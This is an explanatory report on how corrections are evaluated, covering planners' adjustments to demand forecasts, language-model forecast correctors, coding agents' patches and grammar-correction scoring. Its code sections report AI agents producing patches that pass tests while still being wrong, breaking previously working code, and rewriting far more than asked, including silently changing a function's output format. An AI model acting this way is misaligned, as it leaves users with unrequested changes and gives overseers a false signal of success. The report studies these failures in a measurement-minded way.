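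The method of averaging these ratios also matters. If one product's error halves and another's doubles, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like a 25 percent deterioration even though the two changes cancel out in relative terms. Davydenko and colleagues point out that a common scaled measure is equivalent to this kind of average and so favors the base forecast. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes the root, gives 1. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, used it to build the average relative mean absolute error, which would be about 1.85 for the ten products above. That figure describes the typical product, but a company that earns most of its money from the big one may reasonably want to weight the products by value.

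Even a well-scaled error measure does not show whether a correction raised profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts fed into the stock-ordering algorithm raised profit by 4.92 percent on average. The experiment also supported the older view that better forecasts do not necessarily raise profits. One possible reason is that running out of an expensive part may cost far more than having one too many.

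### How often a perfect corrector fails

Suppose a planner knows that a promotion will raise sales by 10 units on average, and the base forecast ignores the promotion. Other influences push sales up or down by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The planner adds 10 to the forecast, which is the best correction anyone could make with this information.

The error e now has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. The planner's change has the wrong sign whenever e is negative, or more than half a standard deviation below its mean, which happens 31 percent of the time. The change increases the absolute error whenever e is below 5, the halfway point between the two forecasts, which happens 40 percent of the time.

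A bad correction can also improve a forecast by luck. If there is no promotion and a planner adds 10 units for no reason, the forecast becomes more accurate 40 percent of the time.

A single case therefore can't show how good a corrector is. An r of −0.5 correctly describes what happened to the forecast, but the planner may still have made the best possible decision. Only the average over many cases shows the difference between the two planners. The first reduces the mean squared error from 500 to 400, while the second increases it from 400 to 500.

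It can take a large number of adjustments to show that a planner's corrections help. The first planner's squared-error gain averages 100 per forecast but has a standard deviation of 400. After 64 independent adjustments, the expected average gain is only two standard errors above zero, and a standard significance test would still miss it about half the time.

Small adjustments are more likely than large ones to have the wrong sign by chance. If the promotion were worth 2 units and the planner added 2, the adjustment would have the wrong sign 46 percent of the time. If both figures were 40, that would fall to 2 percent. Small adjustments should therefore have a worse record than large ones even if planners make both equally well.

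### Upward and downward changes

Much of the later research builds on *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes three of the companies as manufacturers with monthly forecasts and the fourth as a retailer with weekly ones. Planners left most of the forecasts unchanged, so the evidence on adjustments comes from about 12,900 of them.

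| Adjustment | Too small | Too large | Wrong direction | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 33.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% | 29.1 → 39.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.5% | 25.2% | 28.3% | 46.9 → 26.6 |
| Retailer, upward | 17.0% | 32.4% | 50.6% | 32.1 → 64.9 |
| Retailer, downward | 46.3% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 40.9 → 28.5 |

By this measure, downward changes helped and upward changes did harm. Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast, because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 percent, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. For the manufacturers, upward changes reduced the median error from 20.2 to 17.6 percent, so a minority of very bad changes drove up the mean. But downward changes were also in the wrong direction less often, and that result doesn't depend on the error measure.

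The retailer's upward changes were bad by any measure. The forecasts that planners raised had a median error of zero before the change, so there was typically nothing to correct. Fildes and colleagues think much of the bias arose because planners entered the stock they wanted to hold rather than the sales they expected.

Its downward changes look better than they should because the base forecasts were poor. Repeating the previous week's sales would have given an error of 24.5 percent on the same products, compared with 28.5 percent after the planners' work. Forecast value added always depends on the quality of the base forecast, and a weak one is easy to improve on.

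Wrong-direction changes don't seem to be only errors of timing, such as a promotion's effect arriving a month later than the planner expected. If they were, the next month's change should usually be right. At the manufacturers, 33 percent of the adjustments that followed a wrong-direction change also went the wrong way, about the same as the overall rate of 31.6 percent.

In their pooled analysis of six studies, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets confirmed that upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically helped, particularly large ones. The analysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Results also varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, report improvements in forecast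 value added ranging from 16.5 to 84.4 percent, apparently as shares of products. A company will therefore have to measure whether its own planners help.

Promotions are the main reason for many upward changes, but the evidence on them is mixed. In their review, Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study of one manufacturer whose planners often adjusted too far for promotions, and other research in which people forecast too little during promotions and too much in normal periods.

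### Small and large changes

Fildes and colleagues divided the adjustments at each company into a smaller and a larger half, relative to the base forecast, and counted how often each went in the right direction:

| Adjustment | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

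They suggest that planners make large changes when they have reliable information and hedge when they don't. This is plausible, but chance alone would produce a gap in the same direction, as the promotion example shows. The retailer's 36 percent is harder to explain by chance, because a planner who guessed at random should be right about half the time. Skewed sales could account for part of it. If a few very good weeks pull up the average, sales fall below an average-based forecast in most weeks.

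Forbidding small changes did not help when Fildes and colleagues tested it by cancelling the smallest 50 percent of adjustments in data they had set aside. For the manufacturers' downward changes, the mean error rose from 29.8 to 36.0 percent. Small changes go the wrong way more often, but each one does little damage, and cancelling them also loses many modest improvements. The share of changes that went the wrong way is therefore a poor guide to which ones to stop.

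### Very large losses

Petropoulos and colleagues calculated the ratio r for 18,192 adjustments that managers at a pharmaceutical company had made to monthly forecasts for 774 products. They defined a big loss as an r below −1 or above 3, meaning the adjustment more than doubled the error. The last column of the table below is calculated from their published totals. The column before it shows the same categories for the perfect corrector from the promotion example.

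| r | Result | Perfect corrector | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Wrong direction, big loss | 15% | 16% |
| −1 to 0 | Wrong direction, smaller loss | 16% | 21% |
| 0 to 1 | Undercorrection or exactly right | 50% | 36% |
| 1 to 2 | Overshoot that helps | 10% | 13% |
| 2 to 3 | Overshoot that harms | 3% | 5% |
| Above 3 | Overshoot, big loss | 6% | 9% |

The managers' adjustments ended in a big loss 25 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a perfect corrector in the example. The amount of noise in the example is invented, and a different amount would change the perfect corrector's figures, so the comparison can't measure the managers' skill. It does show that even a perfect corrector can look bad when someone grades each case separately. The averages differ more clearly. The perfect corrector reduces the mean absolute error by 11 percent, while the managers increased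 theirs by 2.1 percent on the average relative measure.

Big losses also tended to follow one another, which would not happen if they were independent noise. After a big loss, the next month's adjustment was another big loss 33 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent otherwise. Adjustments that followed a big loss made forecasts 14.2 percent worse than the software's, while the others made them 1.7 percent better.

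When a forecast had been far too high, managers were more likely to raise the next one again than to cut it, so they did not seem to be overreacting to their last error. Petropoulos and colleagues checked whether the managers were waiting for a delayed event, such as a product launch, but found no sign of one in the later sales. They conclude that managers kept acting on unreliable or misread information. Alternatively, managers may adjust the forecasts for some products badly every month, which would make big losses cluster even if no manager reacted to the previous result.

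### When an AI system makes the base forecast

Most of these base forecasts came from simple statistical methods. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners at a large European retailer who adjusted forecasts from an AI system. The data covered 30 million forecasts, one for each product, shop and day in 2019. As in the earlier studies, large upward changes were common but often inaccurate, and large downward changes were rarer and more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

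People may also treat a forecast differently because an AI made it. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. In the laboratory, the type of algorithm made no significant difference on its own. At the retailer, planners made larger changes to the AI forecasts. In both settings, poor performance led to larger changes, and this effect was stronger when the forecasts came from an AI.

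The planners generally changed the forecasts in the right direction, lowering those that were too high and raising those that were too low. They also made smaller changes as the algorithm improved, which is sensible. But a larger change can be better or worse depending on the error, so results about the size of the changes don't establish that the stronger reaction to AI errors was an overcorrection. The retailer's data are also weaker evidence about the AI label than the experiments are, because a new forecasting system can differ from the old one in many ways besides its name.

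A second reviewer can also misjudge a correction. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports two experiments in which supervisors chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision. Supervisors were too optimistic about the revisions, even when told how likely revisions were to improve the forecast. In the second experiment, the guidance gave separate probabilities by the direction and size of the change. Supervisors used the more detailed guidance more, but only when the probabilities differed enough to be noticeable.

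### Language models as correctors

A language model can also do the planner's job, as in Kwon and colleagues' system, JudgeCast. A forecasting model, Chronos-2, makes the base forecasts using only past values. The language model, GPT-5 mini, then estimates whether each outside factor, such as a promotion, should raise or lower the forecast, and how strongly, before choosing a number to add or subtract.

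Once the true values are known, JudgeCast's language model produces four alternative sets of judgements. The system compares the adjustments they produce with the original adjustment, and considers only the best of the five for storage as an example for later forecasts.

Kwon and colleagues tested JudgeCast on seven datasets of electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales. Compared with the best competing method on each dataset, it reduced the mean squared error by 16.7 percent on average and the mean absolute error by 6.5 percent. A comparison with the base forecast is a better test of the correction itself. Calculated from the published errors, JudgeCast reduced the base forecast's mean squared error by about 20 percent on average and its mean absolute error by about 8 percent, with gains on all seven datasets. Squared error fell by much more than absolute error, which suggests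 that the adjustments helped most where the base forecast was badly wrong.

Without the stored examples, the language model made the electricity demand forecasts worse than the base forecast. Storing the model's original adjustments whenever they had improved a forecast didn't reliably help either, and on the shop sales it increased the squared error from 4.6 million to 7.3 million. One possible reason is that some of the stored adjustments had helped only by luck.

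Giving the extra information directly to the forecasting model sometimes worked better than using it to correct the forecast. When Kwon and colleagues did this with Chronos-2, its squared error on German electricity prices was 73, compared with 159 for JudgeCast and 224 for the base forecast. JudgeCast was less sensitive to bad information. After the researchers shifted one input by 12 hours, its error rose to 186, while the direct method's rose to 196. JudgeCast also improved forecasts on three other tasks where the direct method made them worse.

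Kwon and colleagues also examined JudgeCast's three failure modes, using forecasts for one American electricity market. When JudgeCast adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, similar past periods had generally supported the adjustment, but the error went the other way. This happened more often when the extra information was only slightly unusual and the past periods were inconsistent with one another. When the adjustment was needless, nothing available beforehand showed that the base forecast would be so accurate. When the needed correction changed sign partway through, the past periods did not consistently point to a reversal.

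So these failures look much like those of the perfect corrector, but not entirely. A more cautious corrector could avoid the mistake of making a substantial change when the past evidence is inconsistent.

Gains can be far larger when the base forecast misses something obvious. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised forecasts of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. The base forecasts missed the fall in sales over the Spring Festival, and their mean absolute error during the holiday was 857 tickets a day. The language model looked up the same holiday in earlier years and reduced the error to 102. The expected fall in sales was so large that chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, but the result covers only one holiday on one route.

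A corrector also has to notice which forecasts need changing. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models 500 charts of artificial sales histories with forecasts. The researchers had distorted half of the forecasts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.88, and a human expert scored 0.97. Both missed errors and false alarms lower the F1 score.

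In a separate test with information about promotions, every model struggled most when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no increase for the next one. This is when a planner should raise the forecast. Companies have released much stronger models since, but in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the later Claude 4 models.

### Shrinking the changes

If planners tend to overshoot, a company can automatically reduce their changes, for example by using the midpoint between the base forecast and the planner's forecast. Taking the midpoint halves r. An overshoot with r = 2.5 falls to r = 1.25, so a harmful change becomes helpful. But an undercorrection with r = 0.5 falls to r = 0.25, and a wrong-direction change still goes the wrong way, though it does less harm.

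The squared-error formula gives the best amount of shrinking. If the company keeps a fraction k of every change, the average gain is 2k times the average of ea, minus k² times the average of a². This is highest when:

k = average of ea / average of a²

A corrector who is right on average has a k of 1, even if chance makes many individual changes look bad. A k below 1 means the changes are too large on average, and a k above 1 means they are too small. If k is zero or negative, the company should ignore the changes. Halving the planner's changes beats making them in full when k is below 0.75, and it beats making no change when k is above 0.25.

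Halving a correction limits the damage if it is wrong and gives up fairly little if it is right. For the perfect corrector in the promotion example, it reduces the squared-error gain from 100 to 75. For the planner who adds 10 units for no reason, it reduces the loss from 100 to 25.

In the pharmaceutical data, Petropoulos and colleagues halved only the changes that followed a big loss. Those forecasts went from 14.2 percent worse than the software's to 3.5 percent better, and the overall result went from 2.1 percent worse to 1.9 percent better. Discarding the same changes gave an overall improvement of only 1.1 percent, so the changes must have contained some useful information.

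The four-company data show where halving fails. Fildes and colleagues compared it with a fitted rule, which estimated from past data how much weight to give the base forecast and the planner's change, separately for upward and downward changes. These are the mean percentage errors on the data they had set aside:

| Adjustment | No change | Planner's change | Half the change | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
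| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 32.9 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6 | 29.8 | 49.3 | 28.6 |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3 | 47.7 | 38.5 | 27.4 |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 18.9 |

Halving upward changes reduced the damage they did, but ignoring them was still better. Halving downward changes made them less useful, because planners had often cut the forecast by too little already. The manufacturers' figures for halving need some caution, because the columns can't all cover exactly the same forecasts. If they did, the error with a half-sized change would be at most the average of the errors with no change and with the full change, which is 37.4 for upward changes and 41.2 for downward ones. Both published figures are higher. The retailer's figures don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

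The fitted rule did better than halving in all four rows, and for the retailer it also beat both the base forecast and the planners. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, likewise found that a considerable part of the error left after planners' changes was predictable, and that simple models using only the size and direction of the change could correct much of it.

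A fitted rule relies on planners behaving as they did in the past. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners who know software will alter their numbers may put in less effort or distort their forecasts to cancel out the correction. For example, a planner who wants to add 50 units and expects the system to halve the change can enter 100.

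## Corrections to code: bugs fixed, code rewritten and tests broken

A program can be written correctly in many ways, so most evaluators judge it with tests rather than against a single reference answer. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. The evaluator runs the same tests before and after applying the patch, which is the corrector's set of changes to the code.

### What tests can show about a patch

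| Test before → after | What happened | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Fails → passes | The patch fixed the behaviour that the test checks | Recovery |
| Passes → fails | The patch broke something that worked | Corruption |
| Fails → fails | The bug is still there, or another has replaced it | Missed error or wrong repair |
| Passes → passes | The test found no fault before or after | No detectable change |

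Faults that no test covers don't appear in this table. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier exam-score example changes `s > 50` to `s > 49` and also remembers to multiply by 100. If the tests use only whole-number scores, every test passes, and nobody notices the wrong repair.

Programmers call a newly failing test a regression. Most evaluations of code repair start with a bug and can measure both recovery and corruption, unlike Reitich's experiment, which started with working programs.

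Two measures of regressions are common: the share of previously passing tests that fail after a patch, and the share of patches that break at least one test. *TDAD* (2026), a method for helping coding agents avoid regressions, reports both. Under the second measure, a patch that breaks 322 tests counts the same as a patch that breaks one. The method cut the share of broken tests from 6.08 to 1.82 percent. However, agents using the method solved 2 percentage points fewer tasks, mainly because they more often returned no patch and left the error unfixed.

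A newer model can complete more of the requested changes but also break existing code more often. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on numerical computing software, Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3, but the share of its patches that broke an existing test rose from 28.1 to 36.7 percent. The share was 23.6 percent for Codex 5.5 and 16.1 percent for Claude 4.7.

Agents also break their own earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests to change the same software. For every model, regressions were the most common type of first failure. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where an existing test failed, the test checked something the agent had added for an earlier request. The agent could not see those tests or the earlier conversation.

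### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and overfitting if it passes them but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) observes that software engineering researchers typically report plausible and correct patches separately, while AI researchers often report only whether the tests passed.

Much of the evidence on overfitting comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and its patch has to pass tests written by the project's developers.

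Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 plausible patches. Running all the developers' tests, not just the ones the benchmark uses, exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8 percent. 260 patches behaved differently from the developers' fix on newly generated inputs. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because the problem description may allow both behaviours. People examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and four right, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

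*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent, in which 12.75 percent were wrong despite passing the tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write subtly wrong patches and then write tests to catch the ones that existing tests missed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20 percent) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

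One of those tasks required a program to pass on a database password as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were partial corrections that handled the main case but missed others.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 20 percent figure. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections.

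Wu and colleagues decline to combine such rates, because the studies start with different patches and judge them by different standards. The rate was much lower in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, where an online judge with a fuller set of hidden tests rejected only four of 216 plausible repairs, or 1.85 percent. These repairs started from short programs that were already nearly right, which leaves less room for undetected errors than a change to a large project does.

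Software maintainers judge patches on more than whether they pass tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they approved only 68 percent of human patches that the projects had accepted. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written, so the rejection rate isn't an estimate of how many patches were wrong. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to the reviews.

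### When the tests themselves mislead

An agent that writes its own tests can make the same mistake in the test and in the patch, and a test that guided a repair can't serve as an independent check on it. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) had models repair code and then ran AI-written tests on the results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed, but 50 of those failed the developers' tests. After the model used the AI-written tests to revise its patches, Wu and colleagues count 251 that passed, 64 of those failing the developers' tests. So 22 more patches passed the AI-written tests, but only eight more also passed the developers' tests. For GPT-4o, the corresponding increases were 22 and nine.

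Test writers often check that a new test fails on the buggy program and passes on the developers' fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also requires the tests to accept every correct patch in a sample and reject every incorrect one. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up met this stricter standard on 9 percent of tasks, although it distinguished the buggy program from the developers' fix on 59 percent. The stricter standard gets harder to meet as the sample grows, so the 9 percent is specific to this benchmark.

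Tests can also make a good correction look like a failure. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests in the original SWE-bench so specific that they could reject correct fixes. OpenAI had experts filter out such problems in 2024, but some remained. It then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the faults in these tasks, including tests that require details missing from the task description and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose letting incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while a review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent. Using a language model to judge the patches instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because models often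 reject correct code.

### Counting the edits that were needed

Even perfect tests wouldn't detect over-editing, because a completely rewritten program can still behave correctly. To measure it, an evaluator needs to know which lines were wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* plants the bugs so that their locations are known. A language model adds, deletes or replaces one line of a correct program, and the researchers keep the result only if the program then fails its tests. They combine up to four such bugs in one program, at least three lines apart so that the repairs don't interfere. After they removed the easiest cases, 5,751 programs remained.

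A corrector gets the faulty program and returns a new version. For each planted bug, the evaluator builds a copy of the program that contains the corrector's edits for that bug and the known repairs for all the others. If the copy passes every test, the corrector fixed that bug. Two measures follow:

precision = lines in the known repairs of the bugs that were fixed / all lines that the corrector edited

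recall = bugs that were fixed / bugs that were planted

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs and a model edits eight lines. One of the edited lines fixes the first bug, but the second bug remains. Strict precision is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, and recall is 1/2, or 50 percent. The full test suite still fails because of the second bug.

The published results use a more lenient precision, which credits up to two extra lines per bug if the model's own fix needs them. That makes no difference here because one line was enough. If the model's fix for the first bug had needed three lines, its precision would be 3/8, or 37.5 percent.

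The other seven lines could be a needless rewrite of working code or a wrong repair (a failed attempt to fix the second bug), and precision alone can't distinguish the two. Low precision is clear evidence of over-editing only when recall is high or the program passes its tests.

These are some of the results, in percent, for models told to edit minimally:

| Model | Programs that pass | Precision | Recall |
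|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0 | 45.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1 | 39.7 | 71.7 |

GPT-5.1-Codex passed slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but far fewer of its edits were needed. DeepSeek had the highest pass rate and the second-lowest precision.

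DeepSeek and GPT-5.1-Codex have average recall below their pass rates, which is odd because a program that passes all its tests should have no planted bugs left. The likely reason is that these models make large rewrites, and the scoring program then can't match their edits to the planted bugs. The researchers inspected passing programs with imperfect recall and found such rewrites in 70 percent of them. In another 20 percent, the model had chosen a different fix that was just as small. Recall therefore underestimates how many bugs a model fixes when it makes large rewrites.

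The researchers inspected failing programs that each contained some correct edits. Of these, 39 percent had every planted bug fixed but contained a new error, so better bug-finding would not have helped them. Another 31 percent had some bugs left but no needless edits, and the rest had both problems.

Newer models did better on a second set of 484 programs with longer bugs, some of them in files from real projects. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85 percent with a precision of 78 percent, so a high pass rate doesn't require heavy rewriting. GPT-5.5 passed 84 percent, but its precision was only 61 percent.

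Planted bugs may differ from natural ones. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, experts who tried to tell the benchmark's bugs from those in an older collection, DebugBench, were right 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. But the paper also describes DebugBench as synthetic, so this is only weak evidence that the planted bugs resemble natural ones.

### Measuring how much extra code changed

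Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured the size of the rewrite more directly in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They damaged 400 short Python functions, each in one or two places, by a fixed rule such as replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting an index by one. The smallest repair is to undo the damage, which in half of the tasks means changing a single token (a unit of code such as a name, number or operator).

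Let C be the damaged function, G the known repair and M the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess edit distance is:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

If the known repair to a 100-token function replaces one token and the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01, or 0.19. Zhu and colleagues calculate this excess only for repairs that pass the tests, so a model can't score well by changing nothing. They also measure added cognitive complexity, which rises when a repair adds branches or nesting that make the code harder to follow.

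Some repairs were much larger than necessary. One function needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checked inputs, converted data types and handled missing values, none of which the five tests required.

Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195 when the request was simply to fix the function. Zhu and colleagues then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The excess fell to 0.131, added complexity fell by 27 percent, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The effect varied between models:

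| Model | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 91.2% → 93.0% | 0.075 → 0.059 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 82.3% → 83.3% | 0.299 → 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 72.3% → 81.0% | 0.395 → 0.226 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% → 78.2% | 0.232 → 0.171 |

The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 settings, so asking for smaller edits usually didn't reduce correctness. One plausible reason is that a model that changes less has fewer chances to break something.

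To check the measure against human judgement, Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs, without saying which model had written them. When a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review in 94.8 percent of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9 percent. Added complexity matched their preferences only about 70 percent of the time. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers, who didn't ask them which version they would rather have in their software.

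### Could the extra code be an improvement?

An extra check for missing data might prevent a later crash, and marking the repair down for over-editing would then penalize good work. Zhu and colleagues partly tested this by having an annotator examine 100 passing repairs with a high excess distance. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and couldn't decide about four. A high excess distance therefore usually means over-editing (82.3 percent of the 96 clear cases), but using it to identify over-editing would wrongly flag about one repair in six. Only one person did the audit, and the rate applies only to repairs with a high excess distance.

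"Unnecessary" here means that the repair didn't need the edit, though the edit may still have been useful. The kinds of edits give a better idea of the risk. GPT-5.5 sorted 530 of the largest over-edits from five models into categories, and many fit more than one. About 64 percent added broad checks or fallbacks, which are the unnecessary edits most likely to be useful. But 63 percent solved the task again in a different way, and 35 percent changed what the function returned or its effects on other data. Other models agreed only moderately about which repairs belonged in the last group.

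One of those changes was to a function that was supposed to save measurements of processor use as one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs but also made the function save everything as a single list. This looked like an improvement and the tests still passed, but a program that read the file line by line would probably stop working.

Some extra edits were clearly right. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that, among the inspected patches that fixed every planted bug but had imperfect precision, 1.9 percent also fixed real bugs in the supposedly correct original. A reviewer would want to keep those edits, though perhaps as a separate patch.

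Broad rewrites are appropriate when the request calls for them. Zhu and colleagues exclude new features, redesigns and open-ended programming from their study for this reason. The expected size of a change also depends on the project. METR's sample of human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average, while Yu and colleagues put the average for SWE-Bench Pro at 107 lines across four files. Editing 60 lines would be excessive for a one-line bug but normal for a SWE-Bench Pro task.

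Real projects rarely come with a known smallest repair. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) therefore removes parts of a patch and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, the removed part may have been unnecessary, or the tests may not cover it. Even when the researchers removed only code that a self-audit had also marked as unneeded, just 155 of 229 removals were correct. For more than half of the 6,724 patches, the agent's own work contained no separate test command that the researchers could rerun.

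### What reduces over-editing

An instruction to preserve the code is the easiest remedy, and stricter wording can work better. When Zhu and colleagues told Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, to edit at most three lines, the excess distance fell from 0.123 to 0.024 and the pass rate barely changed. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it reduced the excess distance less, to 0.050, but raised the pass rate from 79.0 to 81.3 percent.

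Telling a model to edit minimally doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex had low precision even with that instruction, and its precision was below 20 percent without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 40 points lower without the instruction, so the instruction accounted for much of its precision.

More reasoning has mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues found that, with the plain request, it slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models they compared, but GPT-5.5 added more complexity when it reasoned. With the request to preserve code, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek V3.2 edited more. Larger models generally fixed more bugs but did not always make fewer excess edits. In one family of Qwen models, the excess distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

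Letting a model try again helps it pass the tests but doesn't make its edits more precise. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* allowed models up to three attempts on 500 programs, with or without access to the tests and error messages. They fixed more bugs, but in most cases their precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, a coding agent that could run the tests, was the most precise of the agents, at only about 50 percent. After a test fails, models seem to make another broad rewrite more often than they look for the faulty line.

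Training can produce a more lasting change, but the method matters. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model in several ways and tested it on types of bugs that it had met in training and on new ones:

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess distance, new bugs | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
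| Learning from pairs of small and large repairs | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that copied the smallest repairs learned to undo particular kinds of damage and failed on more than half of the new bugs. Its excess distance was tiny, but this was measured only on the repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many repairs and receives a score for each, kept edits small without reducing the model's general ability. In a simpler experiment with one bug per program, it reduced the excess distance from the untrained model's 0.089 to 0.024, and the pass rate hardly changed.

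The scoring rule penalizes excess changes heavily. A passing repair scores 0.1 minus its excess distance, and a failing one scores −0.2, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failing one. GPT-5.4's average passing repair in the earlier table, before the request to preserve code, would have scored below a failing repair. A developer who mainly needs working software would probably choose a milder penalty.

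Some of the benefit carried over to real bugs in Java, although the training had used artificial bugs in Python. The average number of edited tokens fell from 52 to 35 for the small model and from 40 to 35 for a larger one. With or without the training, the small model fixed only about 7 percent of these bugs and the larger one about 15 percent.

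## Corrections to text: missed errors, wrong repairs and needless edits

Text has no test suite, so an evaluator usually compares the corrected version with an expert's. Grammar correction is the best place to start because its researchers have defined each kind of failure most precisely.

### Four scores for grammar correction

CLEME2.0, the scoring method that Ye and colleagues developed, lines up the original sentence, the system's version and the expert's version. It cuts all three into matching chunks and labels each chunk that the system or the expert changed:

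| The expert | The system | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the chunk | Makes the same change | Right repair |
| Changes the chunk | Makes a different change | Wrong repair |
| Changes the chunk | Leaves it alone | Missed error |
| Leaves it alone | Changes it | Needless edit |

CLEME2.0 has no separate label for partial corrections. In one example, a learner wrote "diagonosed out" and the expert corrected it to "diagnosed". The system fixed the spelling but kept the stray "out", which CLEME2.0 counts as a wrong repair.

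The labels give four scores:

hit = right repairs / errors the expert corrected

wrong = wrong repairs / errors the expert corrected

under = missed errors / errors the expert corrected

over = needless edits / all edits the system made

Suppose an expert corrects six errors in a passage. System A repairs three of them correctly and one wrongly, misses two, and makes four needless edits. Its hit score is 50 percent (3/6), its wrong score is 17 percent (1/6) and its under score is 33 percent (2/6). These add up to 100 percent because each error is either repaired correctly, repaired wrongly or missed.

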